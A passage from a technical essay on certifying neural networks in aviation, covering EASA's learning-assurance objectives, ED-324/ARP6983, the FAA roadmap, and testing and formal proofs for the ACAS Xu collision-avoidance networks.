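The next step is data management, in which the supplier sets quality requirements, collects examples labeled with the correct answers, and divides them into three sets. Engineers use the training set to adjust the weights of candidate networks and the validation set to compare them, and they reserve the test set for the final verification. For safety-related components, no test example may appear in either of the other sets. EASA prefers real-world test data, but if a network imitates an accurate model, all of its test data may come from that model.

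EASA suggests checking whether the data cover the operational design domain by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. With ten bands per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 boxes, which the supplier can easily fill, but eight give 100 million. Camera images can't be described by a short list of parameters, and EASA notes that nobody can codify every background that might appear in one. It says that judging whether the data are complete takes extensive expert work in most cases.

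Before training begins, the engineers write down the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the performance they expect. They also confirm that the network will not keep learning in flight, which EASA does not accept. They then train the network, choose the best version and verify it on the test set. If it performs poorly, they go back and change the data or the training settings, and EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set. Once the engineers have used the test results to improve the network, the test set is no longer independent evidence, and they may have to collect a new one.

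The second half of the W starts from a fixed set of weights. Engineers convert the trained model, usually stored in the training software's format, into an inference model, which runs on the aircraft. They develop it under the ordinary rules for software and hardware, run the same test set through it, and integrate it with the sensors and the rest of the system. DO-178C covers most of the software work. EASA expects to need new guidance for graphics processors and other AI accelerators, whose internal timing can vary in ways existing hardware guidance does not address.

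### Tests and proofs in the verification objectives

For most objectives in Issue 02, EASA names anticipated means of compliance, which are methods that could satisfy the objective. Seven objectives are the most directly relevant to the choice between testing and proof. Those marked LM concern the trained model, and those marked IMP concern its implementation.

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | Evidence EASA anticipates |
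|---|---|---|
| LM-09 | How well the trained model performs on the test data | Test |
| LM-10 | The trained model behaves as its requirements specify | Requirements-based testing "recommended" |
| LM-12 | Small disturbances do not upset the output anywhere in the ODD | Verification cases |
| LM-13 | The trained model copes with adverse conditions | Test cases; formal methods "promising" |
| LM-14 | The predicted limits on generalisation hold | Test |
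| IMP-06 | Conversion for the aircraft has not damaged the model's properties | Specific methods, such as formal methods |
| IMP-11 | The integrated component behaves as its requirements specify | Requirements-based testing "necessary" |

Under LM-09, the applicant measures the network's performance on the test set and passes the result to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. If the cruise network comes within 1,000 feet of the slow program's answer in 99.9 per cent of cases, those engineers have to decide whether the remaining 0.1 per cent could be dangerous. This departs from DO-178C, which relies on the rigour of development and gives software no failure rate. Under LM-14, the applicant also uses the test set to check the generalisation bound, a statistical limit on how much worse the network may do in service than in development.

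LM-10 is closer to ordinary practice. Testers derive test cases from the requirements and confirm that every requirement has at least one. Some requirements would suit a proof just as well, such as the requirement that the network never suggest an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, which is an exact statement about every input. Flight records or simulations are the natural evidence for requirements about averages, such as that the network's advice should save fuel on most flights. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study of formal methods for learning assurance, concluded that such methods can help to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour under several of Issue 02's objectives. It argued from theory and recommended no particular tool.

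Testing and proof compete most directly as evidence of stability and robustness. LM-12 concerns ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise, and the applicant has to cover the whole ODD, including its edges and corners. LM-13 concerns harsher conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera, inputs from outside the expected range, and adversarial inputs chosen to make the network fail. EASA mentions formal methods only under LM-13. It calls them promising but adds that, in the current state of research, they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

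A local evaluation starts from one input, such as a flight at 65 tonnes in standard temperature with a 20-knot headwind. A tool might prove that the advice changes by no more than 1,000 feet for any weight within half a tonne of that input, any temperature within 1 °C and any wind within 5 knots. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but all within one small box. Ten thousand such proofs, one around each flight in a test set, could still leave gaps between the boxes.

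This matters more when a network has more inputs. The box in the example measures 1 tonne by 2 °C by 10 knots, and the ODD measures 30 tonnes by 40 °C by 200 knots, so 12,000 boxes fill the ODD. A tool can check that many for a small network, and the local proofs together then cover every permitted flight. An image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Dividing the brightness of each pixel into two bands already gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes, so proofs can cover only the surroundings of chosen images. EASA's remark is therefore fair for vision networks but too pessimistic for small networks with a few numerical inputs.

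EASA also suggests using formal tools to look for failures. For example, mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method, can treat each ReLU unit as a two-position switch and search for the input that disturbs the output most. Engineers could add such inputs to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so the applicant would have to repeat any proofs and tests of the earlier version.

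Proof has its strongest role in IMP-06, where EASA expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary. Formal methods are only an example, since elsewhere in the paper EASA also mentions running the same test data through the network before and after conversion and comparing the results. But this comparison is weak evidence for inputs outside the test set. Suppose the conversion shifts the network's outputs by replacing its numbers with less precise ones. The largest shift in 10,000 test flights might be 20 feet, while an untested combination of weight and wind shifts the output by 400 feet.

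A proof can limit how far the converted model's output differs from the trained model's for every input, so that results proved for the trained model can be extended to the converted one. Suppose an engineer has proved that the trained model's advice always stays at least 300 feet below the aircraft's ceiling, and that the converted model's advice never differs from it by more than 50 feet. The converted model, which runs on the aircraft, must then keep its advice at least 250 feet below the ceiling, and nobody has to repeat the first proof. DO-333's condition of property preservation serves the same purpose for compiled code.

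For IMP-11, EASA calls requirements-based testing necessary and asks for at least two test environments. In one, the component runs on the computer that the aircraft will use. In the other, engineers install it in its subsystem with representative connections to the sensors and other equipment. As with handwritten software, a proof cannot replace these tests, because proofs rely on untested assumptions about how the hardware behaves.

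The applicant must also decide when testing is complete. Structural coverage still applies to the inference model's code under DO-178C, but EASA relies on coverage of the ODD for the network's behaviour. Under LM-16 and IMP-12, the applicant confirms that the performance evaluation covered all pairs of ODD parameters. This presumably means that for any two parameters, such as weight and wind, the tests include every combination of their bands. With eight parameters of ten bands each, about 120 well-chosen tests can achieve this, compared with 100 million to test every combination of all eight.

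Those 120 tests reach at most 120 of the 1,000 combinations of any three parameters, so they could easily miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. They could also easily miss a narrow spike inside a single band, like the one in the three-unit network described earlier. Pairwise coverage shows where a network has been tried far better than structural coverage does, but it is still a sample. For stability, LM-16 requires coverage of the whole ODD, which a proof can achieve for continuous inputs but sampling strictly cannot.

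### How the demands grow with criticality

Two scales determine which objectives apply to a component. One is the AI level, which describes how much authority the component has. At Level 1, it informs or advises people, who make every decision and carry out every action. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance or nobody involved. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2.

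The other scale is the DAL, or its equivalent in air traffic management. For each objective at each assurance level, EASA specifies whether the applicant must satisfy the objective with independence (someone other than the developer does the checking), must satisfy it without that requirement, or may decide whether to satisfy it. The two scales are largely separate. A component that only displays information is at Level 1, but it can still be safety-critical if wrong information could lead a crew into danger.

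EASA initially accepts learned components on aircraft only at DAL C and below, so they may contribute to a major failure condition but not to a hazardous or catastrophic one. It set this limit because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels do not exist yet and in-service experience is limited. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data are not labelled with correct answers, the limit is DAL D.

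The ceiling also makes statistical testing far more useful. By the rule of three, 300,000 flight hours without a failure would support the target for a major failure condition at 95 per cent confidence. Running continuously, 400 copies would accumulate those hours in a month, compared with 34 years for a single copy. The earlier reservations about test conditions and test oracles still apply, but much of the argument that testing can never be enough concerns levels at which EASA does not yet accept learned components.

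In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign a lower DAL to one item because an independent item protects the aircraft if the first one fails. Issue 02 does not allow this for items inside the AI part of a system, so engineers cannot use it to avoid such limits. On a strict reading, a supplier could not lower a network from DAL B to DAL C by adding a conventional backup. EASA says it will revisit the restriction when it has more experience.

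### The proposed European rules

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is binding law, but it affects aviation mostly through EASA. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules will take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA is preparing those rules under task RMT.0742. According to the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on Issue 02, which gives its objectives more weight than non-binding guidance normally has.

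The first result was NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. It contains EASA's "detailed specifications on artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthiness". According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover AI at Levels 1 and 2 and deal with assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems. It also forbids continuous learning in operation, so developers would retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

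These specifications are general and do not yet connect to the rules for particular kinds of aircraft or operation. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to make that connection. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal. Until EASA completes both steps, applicants depend on special conditions and certification review items. Bezzecchi and colleagues, comparing the two authorities' policies, reported that several manufacturers and suppliers had already applied on that basis, and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

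The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for aircraft if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks. EASA is less strict and asks for explanations suited to each audience, giving pilots what is useful in flight and engineers or investigators more detail. It also accepts that an applicant may be unable to explain a system fully, in which case other measures must reduce the remaining risk. A proof could address part of the pilots' concern by showing that a network never suggests an altitude above the ceiling, but it would not explain why the network chose one permitted altitude over another.

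On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to two more techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. Reinforcement learning requires different evidence because the training data come partly from the network's own actions. A system trained to avoid collisions, for example, is trained only on the encounters that its own manoeuvres lead to, so engineers have to examine the simulator and the rewards as well as a fixed collection of examples.

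*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty". It also describes the ODD as a proxy for traceability. A reviewer who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least check that it occurred within the declared conditions. This check is much weaker because it does not show whether the output is right. The spike in the three-unit network, for example, lay well inside the permitted range.

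The other idea is a credit for net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it might prevent. According to the commentary on the draft, an AI system's required assurance level could be lowered by one if the applicant demonstrates that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, the level could not fall below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

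The argument for this credit is that excessive demands can keep a useful warning system out of aircraft, and people may die without it. But the benefit depends on how well the network works. If an applicant predicts the benefit from simulations and then does less to verify the network, an error in the simulations undermines both the predicted benefit and the justification for less verification. Shadow operations, in which the system runs in service but does not affect the flight, would give firmer evidence, and the commentary lists them among the draft's provisions. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) said that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

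The same paper deals with AI tools that engineers use during development. A tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. This could help an applicant who uses an AI system to search for proofs, because they would mainly have to qualify the proof checker.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE and SAE want ED-324/ARP6983 to be a single standard for machine learning that both EASA and the FAA accept, as DO-178C is for software. The committee drafting it was formed in 2019 and produced a statement of concerns, then a taxonomy of terms in 2024. In August 2025 it described the seventh draft to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

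The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic management. Like EASA, the committee limits its first edition to DAL C for aircraft and to networks that do not learn in operation. The edition covers only supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the correct answer. For air traffic management, it allows one software level higher than EASA accepts in Issue 02. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on any guidance for DAL A or B.

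Its central unit is the machine-learning constituent, which combines one or more models with the data processing they need. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of a single program. In the cruise example, the network and the code that converts sensor readings into its inputs would form one constituent. Grouping them matters because a correct network gives wrong advice if that code supplies the weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

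The lifecycle closely resembles EASA's W. Engineers define the constituent's requirements and architecture, manage the data, and design and train the model. Two kinds of checking accompany this work:

- Validation asks whether the requirements and architecture are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose.
- Verification asks whether the results, including the datasets, the data processing and the trained model, meet those requirements.

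The developers then implement the model under the existing standards, DO-178C for software or DO-254 for hardware, which remain unchanged. They also have to show that the implemented model still performs as the trained one did. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can't check this on each program or chip separately, because a network may be spread over several of them. They have to assess the network with those parts working together.

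The committee's presentation states that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This favours testing. If a requirement permits one wrong answer in a thousand, engineers can estimate the error rate from a large sample, and a single counterexample from a formal tool does not show that the network has failed. Proof is more useful for requirements that allow no exceptions, such as a limit on altitude. The presentation also states that a deployed model is software and either correct or incorrect. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means meeting a requirement that may itself allow some errors.

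The standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee scheduled a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so an applicant in early December 2026 has no published standard to follow. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

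The delay matters most in Europe. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried that the standard would not be ready in time for its rulemaking. EASA also set conditions for recognising the standard, including that it continue to serve both aircraft and air traffic management and reflect experience from a wide range of projects. The FAA's reservations are about the approach itself.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

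The FAA started later. Pham (2024), the agency's chief scientist for AI, writes in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* that an advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency begin work on AI assurance, and that staff started writing the roadmap in May 2023. The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The 31-page document sets out seven principles, and The Air Current, an aviation news service, found no real surprises in it. Weitering (2024) observes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that it gives no dates for adopting AI, whereas EASA's roadmap anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

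The FAA intends to work within existing approval processes and to create new methods only where the old ones are clearly inadequate. It wants to begin with less critical uses and extend them as confidence grows. The first approvals will be for learned AI, whose weights are fixed before it enters service, rather than learning AI, which continues to change. Developers may still retrain a network offline and install a new version, but they must assure the safety of each update, which limits how often they can do so, according to the roadmap as quoted by Unmanned Airspace. As at Airbus and Dassault, automated proofs would have the advantage that a tool could repeat them on the new weights.

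In an early application of the process, Collins Aerospace developed Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A compact neural network replaced a computationally demanding algorithm. Collins chose a function at DAL D, where an error by the network would pose little risk, so that the company and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and methods, along with test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the project as evidence that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. That is a reasonable conclusion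 for an advisory function whose failure would only slightly reduce safety margins, but the project offers little guidance on what the FAA would accept for a network that steers an aircraft away from a collision.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise six characteristics of a trained model that the FAA has described in technical meetings with industry. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and then show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

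| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly |
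| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs |

Testing is the natural way to measure precision and expected error. Sensitivity is a good candidate for proof, because a tool can calculate an upper limit on the change in output for a whole region of inputs. A weakness of the definition of behaviour is that the three-unit network's false alarm would count as intended, since it occurs inside the permitted range. An applicant would have to catch it under another heading, most likely sensitivity, because the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the input moves by only 0.1.

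The FAA objects that the draft ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the finished product. The FAA has a good case, because two teams can follow the same process and produce networks of very different quality, and engineers can examine the network itself once its weights are fixed. The case for emphasising process is that engineers can examine the network only under the conditions they think to check. If the same mislabelled examples appear in both the training and the test data, the network can pass every test, and only a review of how the team collected and labelled the data is likely to reveal the problem.

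EASA's objectives cover both the development process and the product, since LM-09 to LM-14 concern training and the trained model, while others concern data and planning. The FAA prefers evidence about the product, so it should in principle welcome a proof. But the authority still has to examine how the requirements and the data were produced, because a proof takes the requirement and the operational design domain (ODD) as given.

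*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, is the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It evaluates the available verification methods and names collision avoidance as a promising use, but finds that it is still unclear how to certify machine-learned systems with confidence.

Because of these differences, a supplier that wants to sell in both markets could have to collect evidence twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues propose joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, under which each authority can accept the other's findings. They advise suppliers to build learned components in a modular way that can meet whichever side's requirement is stricter, until the two sides agree on a common method.

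## The ACAS Xu lookup table, its neural network version and the simulations that tested it

The neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, have an exact specification, which most learned components lack. The system's designers had already computed a table of advice for 120 million situations, and researchers trained the networks to reproduce it in less memory. An engineer can therefore check a network's answer against the table, though the table may be wrong.

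Collision-avoidance systems act in about the last minute before a possible collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the "ownship" and the other aircraft the "intruder".

### From written rules to a computed table

Airliners have carried a collision avoidance system called TCAS since the 1990s. Its programmers wrote rules that project both aircraft forward in straight lines and choose a climb or descent. Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) that TCAS produced many unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, and that changing one rule could affect the collision risk in ways that were hard to predict. In the early 2010s the FAA began supporting a successor, ACAS X, in which a computer works out in advance the best advisory for every situation. The ACAS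 Xa version advises airliner pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns, because many of these aircraft climb poorly.

The calculation models an encounter as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a penalty or reward for what happens.

In a toy version of the problem, two aircraft are about to pass each other, some number of lanes apart. If they are zero lanes apart when they pass, they collide, which carries a penalty of 100. Every second of turning adds a penalty of 1, because needless alerts annoy pilots and disrupt traffic. If the ownship flies straight, the gap stays the same with probability 0.8 and grows or shrinks by one lane with probability 0.1 each. If it turns away, the gap grows by one lane with probability 0.8 and stays the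 same with probability 0.2, because the response may be slow.

The computer starts at the moment of passing and works backwards. One second earlier, with a gap of zero, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 100 = 80 for flying straight and 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 for turning, so the best action is to turn. With a gap of one lane, the expected penalty is 10 for flying straight and 1 for turning. With a gap of two lanes, flying straight has no expected penalty.

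The computer then uses these results to choose the best action one second earlier. With a gap of zero, turning now has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 6, so an earlier alert is much better. With a gap of two lanes, flying straight has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while turning has a penalty of 1, so the system should wait. This backward procedure, called dynamic programming, finds the best policy for the model, but the advice may be poor if real intruders turn more sharply than the model assumes.

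### Seven inputs, five advisories and too much memory

The ACAS Xu table for turns has seven inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give these ranges for the version that became a neural network:

| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | ρ | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | θ | full circle |
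| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | ψ | full circle |
| Ownship's speed | v_own | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | v_int | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until vertical separation is lost | τ | nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | a_prev | five values |

The five advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second). The table holds a score for each advisory in each state. Because sensors are imperfect, the system considers several possible states, weights their scores by probability and picks the advisory with the highest weighted total. A compressed version of the table must therefore reproduce the scores as well as which advisory scores highest in each state.

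Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The designers removed states where the scores changed smoothly, which cut the table by a factor of 180. The remaining 120 million states have five scores each, and these 600 million numbers take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted a version smaller than 120 megabytes that could run on older avionics, since certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Memory is still a constraint. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest variants of one widely known flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

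### Training the networks

Julian and colleagues first trained one large network with about 600,000 weights and biases. These take up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size.

The usual training method, which minimises the average squared error, worked badly. Suppose the table scores a weak left turn at −10.0 and a strong left turn at −10.2, and a network swaps the two numbers. Both errors are tiny, but the advisory changes. The network matched the table's turn advisories in only 72 to 74 per cent of cases. The researchers therefore increased the penalty when the network scored the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high, which raised the agreement to between 90 and 94 per cent. Over all the table's states, including the many in which no turn is needed, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in about 2 per cent, or roughly 2.4 million states.

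The large network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which was too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. Julian and colleagues divided the table by its nine values of τ and five previous advisories and trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network runs for any given state, and the set is 3 per cent faster than the table. Their paper describes networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, but the ones Bak and Tran analysed have six layers of 50, with about 13,300 weights and biases in each network and 600,000 in the whole set.

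### What the simulations measured

Engineers test such a system on realistic encounters generated by an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of the models used for ACAS X collected nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States and extracted the encounters. The developers then fitted one probability model to the starting positions and speeds and another to the changes from each moment to the next. These models can generate any number of new encounters. There may be too little data on new kinds of aircraft, in which case developers have to rely on expert judgement.

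The main measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision. Since NMACs are rare, engineers often simulate a higher proportion of dangerous encounters than real traffic would produce and give each one a smaller weight in the average.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues ran the large network through 1.5 million weighted encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. The 45 small networks came later, and the 2018 paper reports tests of them on a different set of 10 million encounters. By then the designers had also updated the table to reduce alerts that stop and start again.

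| Encounters | System | NMAC probability | Alerts | Reversals of turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Original table | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 million | One large network | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 million | Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 million | 45 networks, first version | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 million | 45 networks, final version | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.1% | 3.1% |

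The large network had 18 per cent fewer NMACs than the table it imitated. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the gaps between the table's grid points. The table uses the scores of the nearest point, so its advice changes in jumps, whereas a network's output varies smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the network system alerted seven seconds before the table and avoided an NMAC.

In the simulations, the first set of small networks had 25 per cent more NMACs than the updated table. The researchers traced this to an abrupt jump in the scores, which a small network reproduces badly, and to the system's in-flight adjustments to the scores, which the training had not included. They corrected both, and the NMAC probability fell to the table's level.

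The final networks' advantage over the table is too small to be good evidence that they perform better. If all 10 million encounters counted equally, the probabilities would correspond to 1,451 NMACs for the networks and 1,472 for the table. That difference of 21 would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 115 encounters ended differently under the two systems. A more cautious conclusion is that the networks matched the table on average.

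These figures are per encounter, whereas authorities set their targets per flight hour. According to the earlier paper, its set concentrates on near misses, which is why more than half the encounters produced an alert. To get an hourly rate, an engineer would have to multiply the probabilities by how often an aircraft meets such encounters, which depends on where it flies.

### What a risk ratio averages over

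Collision-avoidance studies often report a risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. In 500,000 simulated encounters, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found a ratio of 1.59 per cent for the current version of TCAS when both aircraft follow their advisories, compared with 1.61 per cent for the previous version. TCAS therefore removes about 98 per cent of the risk in these conditions.

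The figure is an average over encounter geometries, sensor errors and pilot responses, weighted by how often each occurs. It counts both the NMACs that the system fails to prevent and those it causes by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Chludzinski (1999) separated the two for TCAS by comparing each simulated encounter with the "planned encounter", meaning what would have happened without the system.

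Suppose a set of encounters contains 10,000 NMACs when no aircraft has a system, and engineers test two versions of one:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs the system failed to prevent | 200 | 100 |
| NMACs the system caused | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 300 | 250 |
| Risk ratio | 3% | 2.5% |

Version B has the better ratio, although it causes 50% more NMACs than version A. There is a good case for choosing it, since fewer aircraft come close to colliding overall. But the ratio would also improve if a designer prevented frequent, hard-to-avoid NMACs while introducing a smaller number in previously harmless situations, and an authority might well want to know about the new ones.

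The comparison between the networks and the table has the same weakness. Suppose one network turns the ownship towards the intruder in a small region of the inputs, which one encounter in a million enters. This adds 10⁻⁶ to an NMAC probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, an increase of less than 1 per cent. If the network also prevents 1 per cent of the other NMACs, the total falls. About ten in ten million simulated encounters would enter the region, but an engineer would notice the fault only by looking at individual encounters. If only one encounter in a hundred million entered the region, the simulations would probably miss it. Formal analysis later found wrong outputs from single networks and whole encounters that end in an NMAC.

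### How the table-based system gained acceptance

The developers of ACAS X considered more than average risk. Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month cycle in which they simulated the system, adjusted its costs and simulated it again. Engineers have also used search programs to look for likely failures in collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a program that searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found an NMAC in 18. Some involved pilots who first manoeuvred against the advisory. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards the other just before they passed, too late for any advisory to help. Many of these cases are extremely improbable, so the 18 per cent is the search's success rate and does not indicate the risk in flight.

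The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters to check its simulation tools and used the data to correct them. These flights were too few to measure the failure probability directly. Even with no failures, the rule of three would only show that the probability is below about 1 per cent, a limit far above the 10⁻⁴ that the simulations estimate. Pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and tracking. ACAS Xu flew on NASA's uncrewed Ikhana aircraft in 2014.

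RTCA and EUROCAE turned the designs into standards. DO-385, for ACAS Xa, appeared in October 2018. In December 2020, RTCA published DO-386, a 1,935-page standard for ACAS Xu that includes a description of the algorithms, and EUROCAE published the European counterpart, ED-275. These standards supply the decision logic as a table, so manufacturers write software to look up values in it instead of translating rules into code. That software still has to meet DO-178C.

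Publishing a standard does not by itself put a system into service. The FAA issued its equipment approval standard for ACAS Xa in February 2020, but Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, told manufacturers that nobody had applied under it by September 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed airliners to use ACAS Xa instead of TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (April 2025) states that no other forthcoming ACAS X variant had approval for European airspace.

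### Proofs about the table

Jeannin and colleagues began publishing formal analyses of ACAS X in 2015. They studied the version that advises climbs and descents, and modelled an encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden events such as a new advisory. They wanted to find the positions from which an advisory is certain to prevent an NMAC.

For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the ownship receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If it accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, it takes about three seconds to reach that rate and ends up 39 feet lower than if it had climbed at full rate from the start. After *t* seconds it is therefore 25*t* − 39 feet above the intruder, which is more than 100 feet once *t* exceeds 5.6. The advisory is safe if the aircraft are still more than 5.6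 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally, or 10.6 seconds if the pilot takes five seconds to react.

Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove conditions of this kind using symbols instead of numbers, so each result covers every combination of speeds and distances that fits the assumptions. They then compared the regions proved safe for each advisory with the advisories in a development version of the table. In some situations, the table gave an advisory outside the region where it was provably safe.

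Such a conflict is not always a fault. The system updates its advice every second, so the table may advise a gentle climb because a steeper one can still be ordered later. Jeannin and colleagues extended their proofs to allow for later advisories. They also assumed that the intruder keeps a steady course, while the table allows for random changes, and this difference sometimes explains a conflict. Developers can still examine the specific situation in which each conflict occurs, and an advisory that fails even against a steady intruder needs a good explanation. Julian, Kochenderfer, Jeannin and colleagues later applied safe regions to the neural networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*.

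### The status of the networks

The networks are a research prototype that compresses an early version of the ACAS Xu table, not the one in DO-386. The approved standards use tables, and nobody appears to have proposed a network version for approval. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues, who include developers of ACAS X, still described the networks as something recent work had explored. Much current research uses simpler, related open-source networks, which Christensen and colleagues call proof-of-concept implementations. They say the state spaces in the full standards are up to 10,000 times the size of the tables behind these simpler networks. Results for the prototype therefore show what an analysis method can find, but they are not evidence about the safety of ACAS Xu itself.

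*Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* holds that authorities cannot certify a neural network version of the table unless someone exhaustively verifies it. No current rule requires exhaustive verification, but the severity of a wrong advisory also makes certification difficult. Maggard explains that the FAA classes a missing or incorrect ACAS Xa advisory as hazardous and requires DAL B for software that could cause one without warning. The agency tolerates a higher failure probability than usual at that level, because pilots can look out for traffic and controllers also keep aircraft apart. If the authorities treat ACAS Xu in the same way, a network that chooses its advisories would need DAL B, which is above the DAL C limit that EASA has set for learned components.

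## Proofs about single outputs of the ACAS Xu networks

The first proofs about the ACAS Xu networks concern open-loop properties, which are statements about what a network outputs for a set of inputs, ignoring what the aircraft do next. For example, the set might be every head-on encounter within a given range of distances and speeds.

Each proof deals with one of the 45 small networks. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and it outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The best advisory has the lowest score, whereas in the table described earlier it has the highest.

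### Turning a property into a question

A property consists of a condition on the inputs and a requirement on the outputs. To check it, engineers ask a solver whether any input meets the condition but breaks the requirement. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) explains the two possible answers. SAT, short for satisfiable, means the solver has found such an input, which is a counterexample to the property. UNSAT means no such input exists, so the property holds.

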